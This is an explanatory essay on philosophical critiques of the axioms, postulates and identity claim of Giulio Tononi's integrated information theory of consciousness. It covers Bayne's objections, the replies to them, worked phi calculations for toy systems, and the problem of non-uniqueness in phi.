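# Philosophical critiques of the axioms and identity claim in Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory

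## What do Tononi's axioms and identity claim say?

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist and psychiatrist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004 and has revised several times since. Tononi starts from a short list of properties that he holds to be self-evidently true of every experience. He infers from them what a physical system must be like to have experiences, and he identifies each experience with a causal structure that such a system specifies. A number called phi (Φ) measures how far the system's causal power is irreducible to that of its parts, and Tononi holds that it is also the amount of consciousness. The definitions use only units, states and causal influence, so in principle they apply to an electronic circuit as much as to a brain.

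"Consciousness" here means subjective experience, such as what it is like to see a blue sky or to dream of a friend's face. It is distinct from intelligent behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* describes a machine that imitates a person perfectly but whose circuits run in only one direction, with no feedback. Under IIT, that machine would have little or no phi.

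Most research on consciousness starts with the brain. Investigators find the neural activity that accompanies experience and then ask why it does. Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, listed facts that make this approach difficult. The cerebellum has more neurons than the thalamocortical system (the cortex and thalamus), yet only the thalamocortical system seems essential to consciousness. Consciousness also fades in early-night sleep and in generalized seizures, although thalamocortical neurons are as active in that sleep as in quiet waking, and even more active in the seizures. Counting neurons or spikes does not explain these facts, and a better count would still not explain why any of the activity is felt. Tononi therefore starts with the features of experience and works towards the mechanism. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026),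 in *Integrated information theory*, describe this as taking the "hard problem", the question of why physical processes come with experience at all, backwards. The theory thus depends heavily on whether its initial description of experience is right.

### The axioms and their postulates

In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2023), which presents the current version of the theory, Albantakis, Barbosa, Tononi and colleagues count a property as an axiom only if it is "immediate and irrefutably true of every conceivable experience". A property is immediate if nobody has to infer it from something else, and irrefutable if denying it leads to contradiction or absurdity. Their model case is the existence of experience, since a person who doubts that her experience exists is having an experience of doubt. They now list existence separately as a "zeroth" axiom; earlier versions included it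 in an axiom of "intrinsic existence". The earlier Scholarpedia article *Integrated information theory* also required the axioms to be complete and consistent, with none derivable from another.

Each axiom has a physical counterpart, called a postulate, that the substrate of consciousness (the set of physical units that specifies an experience) must satisfy. In IIT, to exist physically means to have cause–effect power, the ability to take and make a difference. An observer could establish that something has this power by manipulating it and watching what follows. The postulate of existence is that the substrate's units have such power.

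Albantakis and colleagues illustrate the other five axioms with a single scene, in which a person wakes from dreamless sleep and sees the white wall of her room, her bed and her own body.

According to the axiom of *intrinsicality*, her experience exists "for itself", meaning that she has it whether or not anyone observes it. The corresponding postulate is that the substrate must have cause–effect power within itself, so its units must act on one another. Anything outside the substrate counts only as background. A digital camera's sensor chip fails this requirement because its light sensors don't affect each other, even though its image is informative to a photographer.

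*Information.* Her experience is specific, in that it is this view of this room rather than a generic one. Correspondingly, the substrate in its current state must specify one cause state and one effect state. "Information" in this sense does not require anyone to send or receive a message.

According to the integration axiom, experience is "a whole, irreducible to separate experiences". Someone looking at a room, for example, does not have one experience of its left side and another of its right. The substrate must likewise specify its cause and effect as a whole set of units. If the set could be cut in two without losing anything, it would be two systems.

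*Exclusion.* The experience is definite. It includes the whole scene in front of her, not just the left half, and it doesn't include the wall behind her head. The corresponding postulate is by far the strongest of the five: among overlapping sets of units, only the one with the highest phi is conscious. Albantakis and colleagues work through a network of three units in which one pair scores 0.17, all three together score 0.13, and one member of the pair scores 0.04 alone. The pair is therefore the substrate of consciousness, and the trio and the single unit have no experience of their own, although both score above zero. By the same rule, a group of people in conversation has no group mind, because each brain is far more integrated than the group. Barrett and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic outsiders, say that exclusion, unlike the other axioms, is not obvious from introspection,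 and they call it a reasonable assumption, which is less than the definition of an axiom requires.

According to the axiom of *composition*, the scene has structure. The wall, the bed and the body are distinctions within it, and relations connect them, such as the body being on the bed and the bed being in the room. Physically, subsets of the units must specify their own causes and effects, which must be able to overlap. The full set of such distinctions and relations is the system's cause–effect structure.

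Albantakis and colleagues hold that this list is complete. They considered adding space, the flow of time, a sense of self, mood, and the division between subject and object, but rejected each because an experience without it is conceivable. Some people seem to reach such experiences through meditation or drugs. The theory treats the postulates as necessary for consciousness because every experience must have the corresponding properties, and as sufficient because experience has no other essential property for a substrate to account for. If the list omitted an essential property, meeting the postulates would no longer be enough to justify calling a system conscious. The list has grown since 2008, when Balduzzi and Tononi worked from two properties, information and integration.

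### From a table of transitions to phi

To apply the postulates, an investigator first needs a description of what causes what. In IIT this is the transition probability matrix, a table with a row for each possible current state of the system and a column for each possible next state. Each cell holds the probability that the row's state leads to the column's. The investigator fills in the table by intervention, setting the system to each possible state, letting it run for one step, and recording the result. Passive observation would not be enough, because a system left alone may never enter some of its possible states. Albantakis and colleagues take the completed matrix to capture everything relevant, so intrinsic physical properties and laws of nature play no additional role.

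Two units, A and B, are each either 0 or 1. In one system, each unit copies the other's last state, and in a second, each copies its own. Both systems are deterministic, so every row of either transition matrix contains a single 1 and three 0s, and the position of the 1 is enough to specify the row.

| State now (A, B) | Next state if the units copy each other | Next state if each copies itself |
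|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The measure that Balduzzi and Tononi introduced in 2008 is the easiest to work by hand. It compares how much the current state of the whole system reveals about the previous state with how much the parts reveal when an investigator treats them separately:

φ = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

Here x runs over the possible previous states, p(x) is the probability of x given the current state of the whole, and q(x) is the probability of x calculated from the separated parts.

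Suppose the units copy each other and the system is now at A = 1, B = 0. Without considering the mechanism, the four possible previous states are equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. The mechanism removes all of that uncertainty, because B must have been 1 and A must have been 0. So p is 1 for the state (0, 1) and 0 for the rest. If we separate the units and treat whatever each receives from the other as random noise, A's current state gives no information about A's previous state, which is equally likely to have been 0 or 1. The same holds for B. Combining the two parts gives q = ¼ for every state. The sum is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ¼), which is 2 bits.

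If each unit copies itself, the whole again fixes the previous state with certainty, this time as (1, 0). But A's current state settles A's past and B's settles B's, so the separated parts also assign that state a probability of 1. The sum is log₂(1 ÷ 1), or 0. Both systems resolve 2 bits of uncertainty, but this depends on the units being together only in the first system. Griffith (2014), in *A Principled Infotheoretic φ-like Measure*, reports the same two results, 2 bits and 0. Griffith doubts that mere copying should count as integration, and proposes a rival measure that assigns the two systems equal values.

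Two units can be divided into parts in only one way. Larger systems can be cut in several ways, and phi is calculated using the cut that makes the least difference after correcting for the sizes of the parts. Balduzzi and Tononi give the example of two unconnected pairs of units, where the units in each pair copy each other. The four units together resolve 4 bits, but a cut between the pairs loses nothing, so phi for the four is 0. IIT 4.0 keeps this rule and defends it with the principle that "nothing exists more than the least it exists".

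The 4.0 measure evaluates one specified cause and one specified effect instead of whole distributions, takes the smaller of the two results, and expresses it in "intrinsic bits", or ibits. The self-copying pair still scores 0, but the mutually copying pair can score differently. If each unit in that pair copies correctly only 75% of the time, the 2008 formula gives about 0.38 bits. Tanabe (2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, calculated about 0.66 ibits for the same pair under the latest version of the 4.0 measure.

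In the latest version, *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026) argue that a system must supply itself with alternative states as well as specify one of them, and that a perfectly deterministic system has no alternatives from its own point of view. They therefore cap phi by a term that falls to zero when the specified outcome is certain. Under this rule, Tanabe's formula gives the perfect mutual copiers 0, although comparing the whole with its parts alone would still give them 2. Between 2023 and 2026, the group changed its view of what the postulates require without changing the wording of the axioms, and this moved the copiers from the top of the scale to the bottom.

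All these systems are toys. Barrett and colleagues point out that nobody has computed phi for any real physical system.

### The identity claim

Albantakis and colleagues, of Tononi's group, propose that an experience "is identical to the cause–effect structure unfolded from a maximal substrate", meaning the set of units that the exclusion postulate selects. On this view, the quality of the experience, or how it feels, is that structure. Its quantity is capital Φ, the sum of the irreducibility values of all the distinctions and relations in the structure. IIT 4.0 distinguishes Φ from small φ, which is used to determine which units form a substrate.

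Albantakis and colleagues call the identity explanatory, meaning that every property of the experience must be explained by a property of the structure, with no additional ingredients. They deny that they are matching up two separate things, a feeling and a mechanism. On their view, the experience is identical to the structure that the neurons specify, not to the neurons themselves. Two substrates could have the same Φ but differently shaped structures, in which case they would be equally conscious but their experiences would feel different.

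The best-developed application concerns visual space. Barrett and colleagues summarise Andrew Haun and Tononi's 2019 treatment of it, which uses a grid of units, each connected to its neighbours. Dividing any contiguous patch of the grid cuts a connection, so every such patch contributes to the cause–effect structure, while scattered sets of units contribute nothing as wholes. The patches overlap and contain one another in the same pattern as the spots a person can pick out in her visual field. According to the identity claim, the feeling that space is extended is that pattern of overlaps. The match is evidence that the two structures resemble each other, but it takes a further argument to show that they are identical.

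The claim also implies that some very simple devices are conscious. In 2008 Balduzzi and Tononi used the photodiode, a light sensor with two states, as an example of something that presumably has no experience of light and dark. But in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, the founding statement of IIT 3.0, Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) counted a photodiode as minimally conscious if it had a one-bit memory as well as a detector. The detector and memory act on each other, the pair meets the postulates, and the theory sets no minimum size. IIT 3.0 called the structure a "conceptual structure" and defined Φ as the distance between the intact structure and the partitioned one, whereas IIT 4.0 adds up the values of the components and assesses the relations among them explicitly. Later versions still count very small systems as conscious. Mayner and colleagues find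 that a single isolated unit that keeps its state with a probability of 0.744 has a phi of 0.427 ibits, and by their criteria such a unit is a substrate of consciousness.

### Where the argument can fail

Critics can deny that Tononi's axioms are self-evident, or accept them only in a sense too minimal to favour one theory over another. The philosopher Tim Bayne took this approach in 2018. Someone who accepts every axiom can still reject the inference to the postulates, which Albantakis and colleagues themselves present as an "inference to a good explanation", not a deduction. One can also accept the postulates as a fair account of what brains need to be conscious without accepting the identity claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a less ambitious theory could have stopped at the list of physical conditions. Barrett and colleagues describe a still more modest "weak" IIT,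 limited to finding neural features that help explain consciousness in particular experiments. Bjorn Merker, Kenneth Williford and David Rudrauf attacked the identity claim in 2022, arguing that phi measures something other than consciousness, an objection that would stand even if all the axioms were true.

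## Are the axioms self-evident, and do they constrain a theory?

Tononi's axioms can support a theory of consciousness only if they are true of every possible experience and favour some accounts of consciousness over others. In *On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness*, Tim Bayne (2018) concluded that none of the five axioms of IIT 3.0 meets both requirements. Most of them can be read in several ways, and any reading that would exclude a serious rival theory is open to dispute.

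Bayne judges self-evidence by the views of the community of consciousness researchers, not by one person's conviction, because almost any claim about consciousness might strike somebody as obvious. If reasonable people understand a claim, reflect on it seriously and remain unconvinced, he takes that as evidence that it is not an axiom. This strict standard fits the 2014 description of the axioms by Oizumi and colleagues as truths that "cannot be doubted and do not need proof". Universality is also a demanding requirement, because Tononi intends IIT to cover infants, brain-damaged patients, other animals and machines, and an axiom must hold for any experience that any of them could have.

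### The five axioms

If the IIT 3.0 axiom of "intrinsic existence" means only that consciousness is real, Bayne is willing to grant that it is self-evident, although illusionists such as Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish would not. But nearly every theory of consciousness assumes that consciousness is real, so the axiom threatens only illusionist theories, whose defenders already reject it. The axiom constrains theories more if it means that consciousness is an intrinsic property, one that a creature has solely because of how it is in itself. Externalists such as Fred Dretske and Michael Tye deny this. They hold that what a person experiences depends partly on her history or surroundings, so two people with identical brains could have different experiences. Externalism is controversial, but Bayne does not think it is self-evidently false.

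Composition seems true of an adult looking around a room, who can pick out a piano, a colour and a book. It is less clear that the experience of a newborn, a meditator or a very simple organism has parts. Tononi cannot easily dismiss this doubt, since he grants a trace of consciousness to a photodiode, and something that simple might well have an unstructured experience. Even if all experience is structured, every existing theory accepts that it contains differences. Theorists disagree about which differences there are and what produces them, and the axiom doesn't help settle that. Bayne contrasts the axiom with the "intermediate-level" theory, whose defenders restrict the contents of consciousness to one middle stage of perceptual processing. That restriction does constrain a theory, but they offer it as an empirical claim about human beings.

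Bayne finds the information axiom one of the most puzzling of the five. It says that each experience is the particular way it is, which is also true of every toaster and hamster. He looks for a stronger claim in an argument that Tononi made in 2008. When a blank screen lights up, a photodiode distinguishes two possibilities, whereas a person distinguishes the lit screen from a red screen, a green screen and every frame of every film ever made. This suggests that a creature can experience one thing only if it could also experience many others. Taken literally, that is false, because people with achromatopsia have lost the ability to see colours but still see light and dark, so they can experience a lit screen without being able to experience a red one. Requiring a narrower range of alternatives might avoid the problem, but Bayne sees no clear way to choose that range.

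He also considers conceptual role semantics, the view that a state gets its content entirely from its relations to the system's other states. Few philosophers accept this view, and it implies that two people share either all of their content or none of it. Experimenters assume otherwise whenever they study how different people perceive the same shape.

To illustrate the integration axiom, Tononi's group used the word "SONO" on a blank page. Seeing it as a word is more than seeing "SO" and seeing "NO", because a person could see both halves without taking them as one word. If the axiom requires all of a person's experiences to combine in this way, it has counterexamples. Patients with associative agnosia see the features and parts of an object but cannot put them together. Someone can also hear birdsong while feeling a dull pain in her calves, without the two combining into anything further.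 The axiom would be even less plausible if it meant that the birdsong and the pain could not exist without each other, since two people in different moods could then never have the same experience of a shape.

Bayne has defended a limited form of phenomenal holism, the view that a person's whole experience is the basic unit and is not assembled from simpler ones. But he denies that holism could be an axiom. Introspection doesn't show whether an experience is built from simpler ones, so an atomist, who thinks it is, can describe it in the same words as a holist.

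The exclusion axiom states that experience is definite. Every theorist agrees that some things are clearly in a person's experience and others, such as her blood pressure, clearly are not. That agreement allows for borderline cases. Someone who glimpses a tiger sees stripes, but it is doubtful that her experience represents exactly 78 of them. If the axiom rules out such vagueness, it is substantive but disputed.

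IIT 3.0 also applied exclusion to time, so that each instant of consciousness has a definite duration, which Tononi's group put at anywhere from a few tens to a few hundred milliseconds. Bayne asks how a duration that varies so much could constrain a theory, and he doubts that anyone can introspect it. People can often tell that one event seemed to follow another, but they judge fine timing badly, and they can only infer from those judgements how long the experience itself lasted.

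### Consciousness as a natural kind

Bayne also thinks the axiomatic method is wrong for studying consciousness, because it belongs to mathematics and logic and has no place in standard accounts of explanation in the life sciences. Consciousness may have no essential subjective features beyond the fact that there is something it is like to be conscious. If it does have others, people may be unable to identify them, because each person has direct access only to her own experience.

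He proposes to treat consciousness as a natural kind, like gold, water or hepatitis. Research on hepatitis began with signs that tended to occur together. Investigators looked for the cause and found certain viruses, which doctors can now test for to diagnose the disease. Researchers on consciousness would likewise collect its signs, see which ones occur together and look for the mechanism responsible. They would study how consciousness relates to attention, working memory and the control of behaviour, as well as how it feels. A sign could be useful without being essential to consciousness, and cases in which only some of the usual signs are present could help to identify the mechanism.

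IIT could still be pursued under this method. Bayne accepts that human experience is typically unified and that a theory should explain why. He counts it in IIT's favour that the theory offers a natural explanation, which many of its rivals do not attempt. Integrated information could then remain a hypothesis about the mechanism, but IIT's proponents could not claim to know in advance that all consciousness is unified.

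### Mørch and Klein reply

Two philosophers replied to Bayne in the Brains Blog's *Symposium on Bayne*. Hedda Hassel Mørch defended the axiomatic method, and Colin Klein proposed reinterpreting it.

Mørch argues that an axiom needs to be self-evident only upon introspection, which allows for a good deal of disagreement. Externalists mostly rely on considerations other than introspection, such as how to fit consciousness into the rest of science. Some appeal to introspection, saying that colours and shapes seem to belong to the objects a person sees and not to her experience. Mørch replies that people can misjudge experiences they perceive correctly. Tononi would then need a reason to trust his judgements over theirs, and she suggests that experiments could supply one. If an axiom leads to a postulate that passes empirical tests, that success supports the axiom, which in turn supports applying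 the postulate where no test is possible.

Mørch's other argument is that a universal theory of consciousness needs some principle that observation alone does not justify. Researchers can check a theory against people who report their experiences, and perhaps against closely related animals, but they cannot check it in the same way against an unresponsive patient, a distantly related species or a machine. She thinks the most plausible source for the principle is how experience seems from within. She adds that Bayne also needs an assumption, namely that consciousness is a natural kind, which some theorists deny.

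Bayne answers that externalists need not distrust introspection in general. A person can learn from introspection what her experience is like without learning whether it depends on anything outside her. He is also uneasy about a method that, on Mørch's account, physicalists would have reason to reject. But his main doubt is whether introspection can reveal what is essential to all experience. It might reveal which features a person's own experience must have and, with some optimism, which features all human experience must have. He struggles to see how it could do the same for cephalopods such as octopuses. Human experience might be unusual, and IIT's supporters have extra reason for caution because the theory attributes consciousness to some very simple systems.

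This is a serious problem for Mørch's proposal. The experiments that would vindicate the axioms, like the introspection, are limited to humans and similar animals, so neither provides evidence from the remote cases for which she wants the axioms. Her argument from necessity shows at most that a universal theory requires some principle, not that such a theory is available or that Tononi's five axioms are the principle it requires.

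But Bayne's alternative has the same difficulty. Mørch points out that the mechanism behind human consciousness will belong to many kinds, some narrow enough to include only certain brains and others broad enough to include machines. Finding the mechanism would not settle which kind matters. Bayne agrees "wholeheartedly" and calls this one of many tough challenges. He defends the natural kind approach as a reasonable place to start, because psychological properties are normally natural kinds, but accepts that it may fail, as it did for phlogiston.

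Klein largely accepts Bayne's criticisms but thinks the axioms could serve a different purpose. For centuries people took Euclid's postulates to be obvious truths about space. Mathematicians then found consistent geometries that contradict them, and physicists found that one of these fits spacetime better. Euclid's postulates now define one class of mathematical systems, or models, and which real things resemble those models is a separate question. Dry spaghetti is not a Euclidean line, but it is close enough for some purposes. IIT's axioms and postulates could likewise define a class of models whose properties are worth working out, whether or not the axioms are self-evident. Somebody would still have to show that the models describe actual consciousness, and Klein regards the connection with brain data as the theory's weak point.

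Bayne does not object to models, but he asks how researchers would choose between them, since different models will imply different conclusions about which brain-damaged patients and machines are conscious. He would choose by looking for the mechanisms behind the signs of consciousness, and he wonders how much of the axiomatic approach would then remain. Little would remain if the approach was meant to identify the right theory before the brain research began.

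### How Tononi's group has defended the axioms since

The group has since changed the standard for an axiom. In *Axioms & Postulates*, on the theory's official wiki, Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2024) write that the axioms are "not necessarily self-evident" but are irrefutable, because anyone who tries to doubt them ends up confirming them. By this standard, disagreement among researchers no longer counts against an axiom, since the dissenters may not have tried to doubt it in the proper way.

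Tononi and Boly (2025), in *A Consciousness-First Approach to What Exists*, test each axiom by trying to conceive of an experience that lacks the property it describes. They report that in each case the imagined experience still has the property.

| Axiom | Attempted exception | Result, according to Tononi and Boly |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | An experience that is for someone else | It is that other person's experience |
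| Information | An experience other than this one | It is that specific experience |
| Integration | A flash and a bang that seem independent | They form one experience, a "flashbang" |
| Exclusion | An experience with more or less in it | It is that larger or smaller whole |
| Composition | An experience that is some other way | It has that other structure |

The integration test answers several of Bayne's counterexamples. Birdsong and a pain need not combine into anything further, as long as they occur together in one experience, and the same is true of the disconnected parts that a patient with agnosia sees. Albantakis and colleagues had already argued in IIT 4.0 that anyone who tries to imagine a disunified experience imagines two experiences, each of which is unified. But this makes the axiom very weak, because it does not imply that a creature has only one experience at a time. If an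 octopus had a separate experience for each arm, each of the eight would be a whole and the axiom would hold.

The weaker axiom may still be useful. In the comments on the Brains Blog symposium, Niccolo Negro questioned whether an axiom must constrain theories, since its purpose is to describe experience correctly. That seems right for integration, because every theorist can accept that a flash and a bang occur together in one experience, yet many theories fail to explain why. Bayne's own remark about unity implies that a fact everyone accepts can still favour the theory that explains it. Bayne's test is too strict if it requires every useful starting point to contradict some rival theory. But a fact of this kind supports IIT only if IIT explains it better than other theories do, and an axiom cannot establish that.

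The test does less to support information and exclusion. A toaster other than this one would be that specific toaster, and a heap with ten more stones would be that larger heap, so passing the test reveals nothing distinctive about experience. Tononi and Boly could answer that everyday objects exist only relative to an observer, whereas an experience is specific for itself. But that claim is part of the ontology they build on the axioms, so it can't help to establish them. The test also doesn't deal with the tiger example, because an experience with no exact number of stripes is still all that it is.

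An externalist can accept intrinsicality as Tononi and Boly now put it, agreeing that her experience is hers alone while holding that her history helps to determine what it is like. Illusionists, however, can grant that a person who doubts her experience is really doubting, but deny that the doubting has the phenomenal character in question.

Tononi's group has made an admission that weakens its case for treating composition as an axiom. In *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) distinguish contents that people can partly break down by introspection, such as visual space, from "narrow" ones that they can't. Redness "just feels monolithically red", and tastes and smells are also hard to analyse. Hendren and colleagues expect these narrow contents to have an internal structure that is yet to be discovered. Yet Tononi and Boly refuse to count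 space as an axiom because a purely olfactory experience is conceivable. If someone's whole experience could be a single smell, introspection would not show it to be structured. The group would have to infer the structure from the theory, so composition would not be immediate in the way an axiom requires.

Two other claims that Bayne criticised are no longer part of the axioms. Tononi and Koch had included in the information axiom the claim that each experience differs from a large number of possible alternatives. Hendren and colleagues now treat this as a logical consequence of the axiom rather than part of it, so the achromatopsia example no longer applies to the axiom itself. The axiom still states that experience is specific, which Bayne called a tautology. Recent statements of the exclusion axiom also omit the speed at which experience flows. Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026), in *Consciousness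 as Intrinsic Structure*, explain that "an experience" always means the shortest experiential moment, and that a feeling of succession within it is not a succession of feelings in clock time. This removes any need to introspect a duration in milliseconds, but it makes the shortest moment part of the definition of an experience, and Bayne had questioned whether people have reliable access to such moments.

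His doubt about octopuses remains. For other species, Tononi and Boly recommend an inference from a good explanation of human consciousness, and suggest that detailed wiring diagrams of animal brains could show whether there is something it is like to be a bee. That inference assumes that experience has the same essential properties in bees, which is the disputed point. The conceivability test is supposed to guarantee this, but it relies on human imagination, and Hendren and colleagues themselves list the ability to "imagine and evaluate alternatives" among the limits on introspection. A true contradiction would be impossible for an octopus as well as for a human. But if the contradiction comes only from what "an experience" means, the axiom can cover every species without showing how their minds differ from other things in nature.

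Tononi and Boly also write that the axioms came from an attempt to find a good explanation of consciousness. That is closer to Mørch's picture, in which axioms and evidence support each other, than to the 2014 description of the axioms as indubitable truths. The IIT wiki grants that an axiom may look trivial until someone pairs it with its postulate. The postulates are not trivial, since an externalist who accepts that her experience exists for itself can still deny that its substrate must have cause–effect power within itself. Tononi and Boly agree that denying a postulate, unlike denying an axiom, leads to no absurdity.

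## Do the postulates follow from the axioms?

An axiom does not entail its postulate if someone can accept the axiom and reject the postulate without contradiction. This matters because researchers calculate phi from the postulates, not directly from the axioms. Every experience might be specific, unitary and definite, as Tononi says, even if brains produce experience by some means other than irreducible causal power, in which case the truth of the axioms would not support phi.

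### Deduction and abduction

Tononi's group has described the step from axioms to postulates in different ways. Oizumi and colleagues called a postulate an "unproven assumption" about the physical world, but they also wrote of deriving the postulates from the axioms. *System Integrated Information* (2023) translates the axioms into postulates, and Albantakis and colleagues infer the postulates from the axioms. Bayne thinks this language could describe two main kinds of argument, deduction and abduction. In a deduction, the postulates would follow necessarily from the axioms, as theorems of geometry follow from Euclid's. In an abduction, they would be inferred as the best explanation of the axioms, as we infer from wet streets that it rained last night.

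An axiom is about experience and a postulate is about physical units, so a deduction needs a bridging premise that mentions both. For integration it might run like this:

- Every experience is a unified whole (the axiom).
- Only units that are causally irreducible as a set can be the substrate of a unified experience (the bridging premise).
- So the substrate of every experience is causally irreducible as a set (the postulate).

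The argument is valid, but a critic can accept the axiom and deny the middle premise. Each of the other axioms needs its own premise to yield its postulate, which the critic can also deny.

Moon (2019), in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, thinks such premises are fairly easy to find for information and integration. For information, the reasoning is that a mechanism that carries no information could not contribute to something essentially informative. Moon calls this inference plausible or intuitive but does not offer it as a proof. It seems to rely on a general rule that whatever contributes to a thing must share its essential features. That rule is false, since letters contribute to the meaning of a sentence although no letter means anything by itself.

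Abduction is the more defensible reading, and Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who has long worked with Tononi, has described the step as abductive. On this reading, the link from axioms to postulates need not be self-evident, but the postulates must be compared with other explanations. Someone who infers rain from wet streets, for example, should check whether the roofs are wet too, because a street-cleaning lorry could also have wet the streets. Bayne objected in 2018 that the IIT literature did not even consider other explanations of the axioms, let alone show that they were worse. IIT 4.0 describes the step as inference to "a good explanation" rather than the usual "best" one, which is a weaker standard because two incompatible explanations can both be good.

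Supporters of global workspace theory could try to explain the unity of experience differently. They hold that a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so they could say that experience is unified because all of a person's conscious contents are available to the same set of systems at once. Tononi's group can answer that availability is a fact about what a brain does with information, and does not explain why the experience is felt as one. That may be right, but the axioms alone cannot decide which theory explains unity better.

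In a 2022 commentary on the critique by Merker and colleagues, Niccolò Negro looked for a form of inference that would match axioms to postulates. He considered two forms, and how well each works depends on the axiom.

### From "for itself" to acting on itself

The argument for intrinsicality goes from an experience that exists "for itself" to a substrate with causal power over itself. Merker, Williford and Rudrauf (2022), in *The integrated information theory of consciousness*, object that acting back on itself does not give a system a subject or a viewpoint. In a building with a thermostat, for example, the thermostat responds to the temperature, the heating changes the temperature, and the change acts on the thermostat. This loop is inside the building, but it is no reason to think that the building has a point of view. On this objection, "for itself" means presence to a subject in the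 axiom but only feedback in the postulate, and the argument depends on using the same words for both.

Negro, Tononi's group and Andrew Haun all replied. They could answer that the postulate is only one of several conditions, and that the building would have to meet the others too. They could also answer that the objection requires something the axiom does not contain. Albantakis and colleagues left the self and the subject–object division off their list of axioms, so the postulates need not supply them.

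These defences raise two problems. Some part of the thermostat's loop might meet all the conditions, and IIT's supporters would have to accept that result, because the theory already counts a photodiode with a one-bit memory as minimally conscious. And if "for itself" implies no subject, it is harder to say what the phrase adds to the claim that the experience exists.

Haun drew on the grid account of visual space that he developed with Tononi. It suggests that a viewpoint might be treated as part of the structure of some experiences, which a theorist could look for in the cause–effect structure. But a field can be extended without being seen from a particular place, and nothing in a uniform grid marks the observer's position. Rudrauf and Williford's competing proposal models subjective perspective with projective geometry, the mathematics of how a scene looks from a point. On the abductive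 reading, the two accounts should be judged by how well they explain perspective, and IIT's axioms give no reason to favor its own account in advance.

### Experiences nobody is having

Merker and colleagues, and Romain Brette in a 2022 commentary, questioned the information axiom by asking how experiences a person is not having could inform the one she is having. If she sees a white wall, it is hard to understand how a red wall she does not see could be part of what her experience is like. Larissa Albantakis replied that the axiom is only the claim that the experience is specific, not that unseen alternatives are part of it.

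That protects the axiom, but the postulate reintroduces the alternatives. Calculating phi requires considering every state the system could be in, and IIT treats all of them as equally likely beforehand. If both two-unit systems from earlier start at A = 1, B = 1, they stay in that state forever, so they have the same history and the same future. Yet on the 2008 formula, the system whose units copy each other scores 2 bits and the system whose units copy themselves scores 0, purely because of what each would do in states that neither will ever enter.

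A defender can say that causation always works like this. A glass on a shelf is fragile now, even if nobody ever drops it, because of how it is made. Likewise, the wiring that links A to B is present now, and statements about other states are just how an investigator describes it. This is a good reply to the charge that IIT makes experience depend on something unreal, but it does not show that wiring that is never used should affect how an experience feels. That claim is a bridging premise that the specificity of experience does not imply. The alternatives are no less important now than they were at the time of the exchange, because the cap that Mayner and colleagues put on phi in 2026 depends directly on them.

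### One definite experience, or several

The gap between axiom and postulate is widest for exclusion. Suppose a bacterium on its own has more phi than any set of units that overlaps with it, and so has some faint experience. An experimenter then puts it into a community of microbes that interact so closely that the whole community has more phi than the bacterium. According to the exclusion postulate, the bacterium stops being conscious, even though its internal chemistry may not change. Its experience returns when the experimenter takes it out.

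The axiom doesn't seem to require this. If the bacterium kept its faint experience while the community had a richer one, both experiences could be definite, each containing what it contains and nothing else. Barrett and colleagues interpret the axiom more strongly, as saying that no experiences with more or less content exist alongside a given one. That would rule out the nested case, but a conscious being could hardly discover it by introspection, since neither the bacterium nor the community would have access to the other's experience.

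The example also raises a conflict between exclusion and intrinsicality. Whether the bacterium is conscious depends on its surroundings, and Barrett and colleagues cite Hedda Hassel Mørch's 2019 argument that this dependence is inconsistent with consciousness being an intrinsic property. Mørch thinks the same problem faces almost any theorist who builds consciousness out of more basic physical properties and denies that conscious systems can overlap.

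Tononi's group gives two reasons to forbid overlap. First, without such a rule, a person's brain would be conscious, and so would the same brain minus one neuron, or minus another, so her head would contain many nearly identical subjects. Second, the group appeals to a causal version of Occam's razor, according to which we shouldn't posit more causes than necessary. If the most irreducible cause already accounts for every difference, the weaker candidates add nothing. Moon accepts that this explains why a single cause should be the most irreducible one, but denies that it explains why there must be a single cause, since the minimum number of causes may be two.

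Moon tries to supply the missing premise for mechanisms, the subsets of units that contribute the parts of an experience. Moon considers a mechanism that specifies two different irreducible causes and effects. If both contributed to the same experience, Moon argues, they would put two qualities in one place, such as red and blue at the same spot in the visual field. The colours could not blend into purple, because in IIT only several mechanisms together can integrate information. If they contributed to two separate experiences, those experiences would overlap because they shared a physical basis, as when someone with synaesthesia hears colours. Experience would not be exclusive in either case, so Moon concludes that each mechanism must specify only one cause and effect.

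The red-and-blue argument works only for someone who already accepts IIT's account of how mechanisms produce qualities. The synaesthesia argument is weaker. A person who hears colours has one experience that contains both colour and sound and is as definite as any other. Her case gives no reason to deny that two subjects could share some neurons while each has a definite experience of her own. The argument for exclusion is stronger as an inference to the best explanation, because a ban on overlap would explain why people seem to have one mind each. But a rule that picked the largest integrated system, or the one with some particular function, would explain this too.

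### From the postulates to one formula

Someone who grants all the postulates still has to turn them into mathematics. In *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, Barrett and Mediano (2019) argued that if phi is the quantity of consciousness, as the identity claim holds, no other formula should fit the axioms equally well, and phi should have a definite value for every physical system. They argued that phi failed these standards in three ways.

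IIT 3.0 requires every mechanism to have one cause, defined as the set of units whose past states it constrains most irreducibly. Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, found that this definition can fail because several sets sometimes tie. Their example is a system of one AND gate and one OR gate, both currently off. Because the AND gate is off, its two inputs were not both on a moment ago. Three candidate causes (one unit, the other unit, or the pair) all have an irreducibility of 1/6, and IIT 3.0 has no general rule for choosing among them.

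A tie matters because the rest of the calculation uses the probability distribution attached to the chosen cause as well as the number 1/6, and the tied causes have different distributions. For a simplified structure containing only the AND gate's contribution, Hanson and Walker get a Φ of 5/36 if they choose the pair for both cause and effect, and 5/72 if they choose the single unit. For the full system, resolving the ties in every possible way produced 83 values, some zero and some above zero, so by the theory's own definition the system both is and is not conscious.

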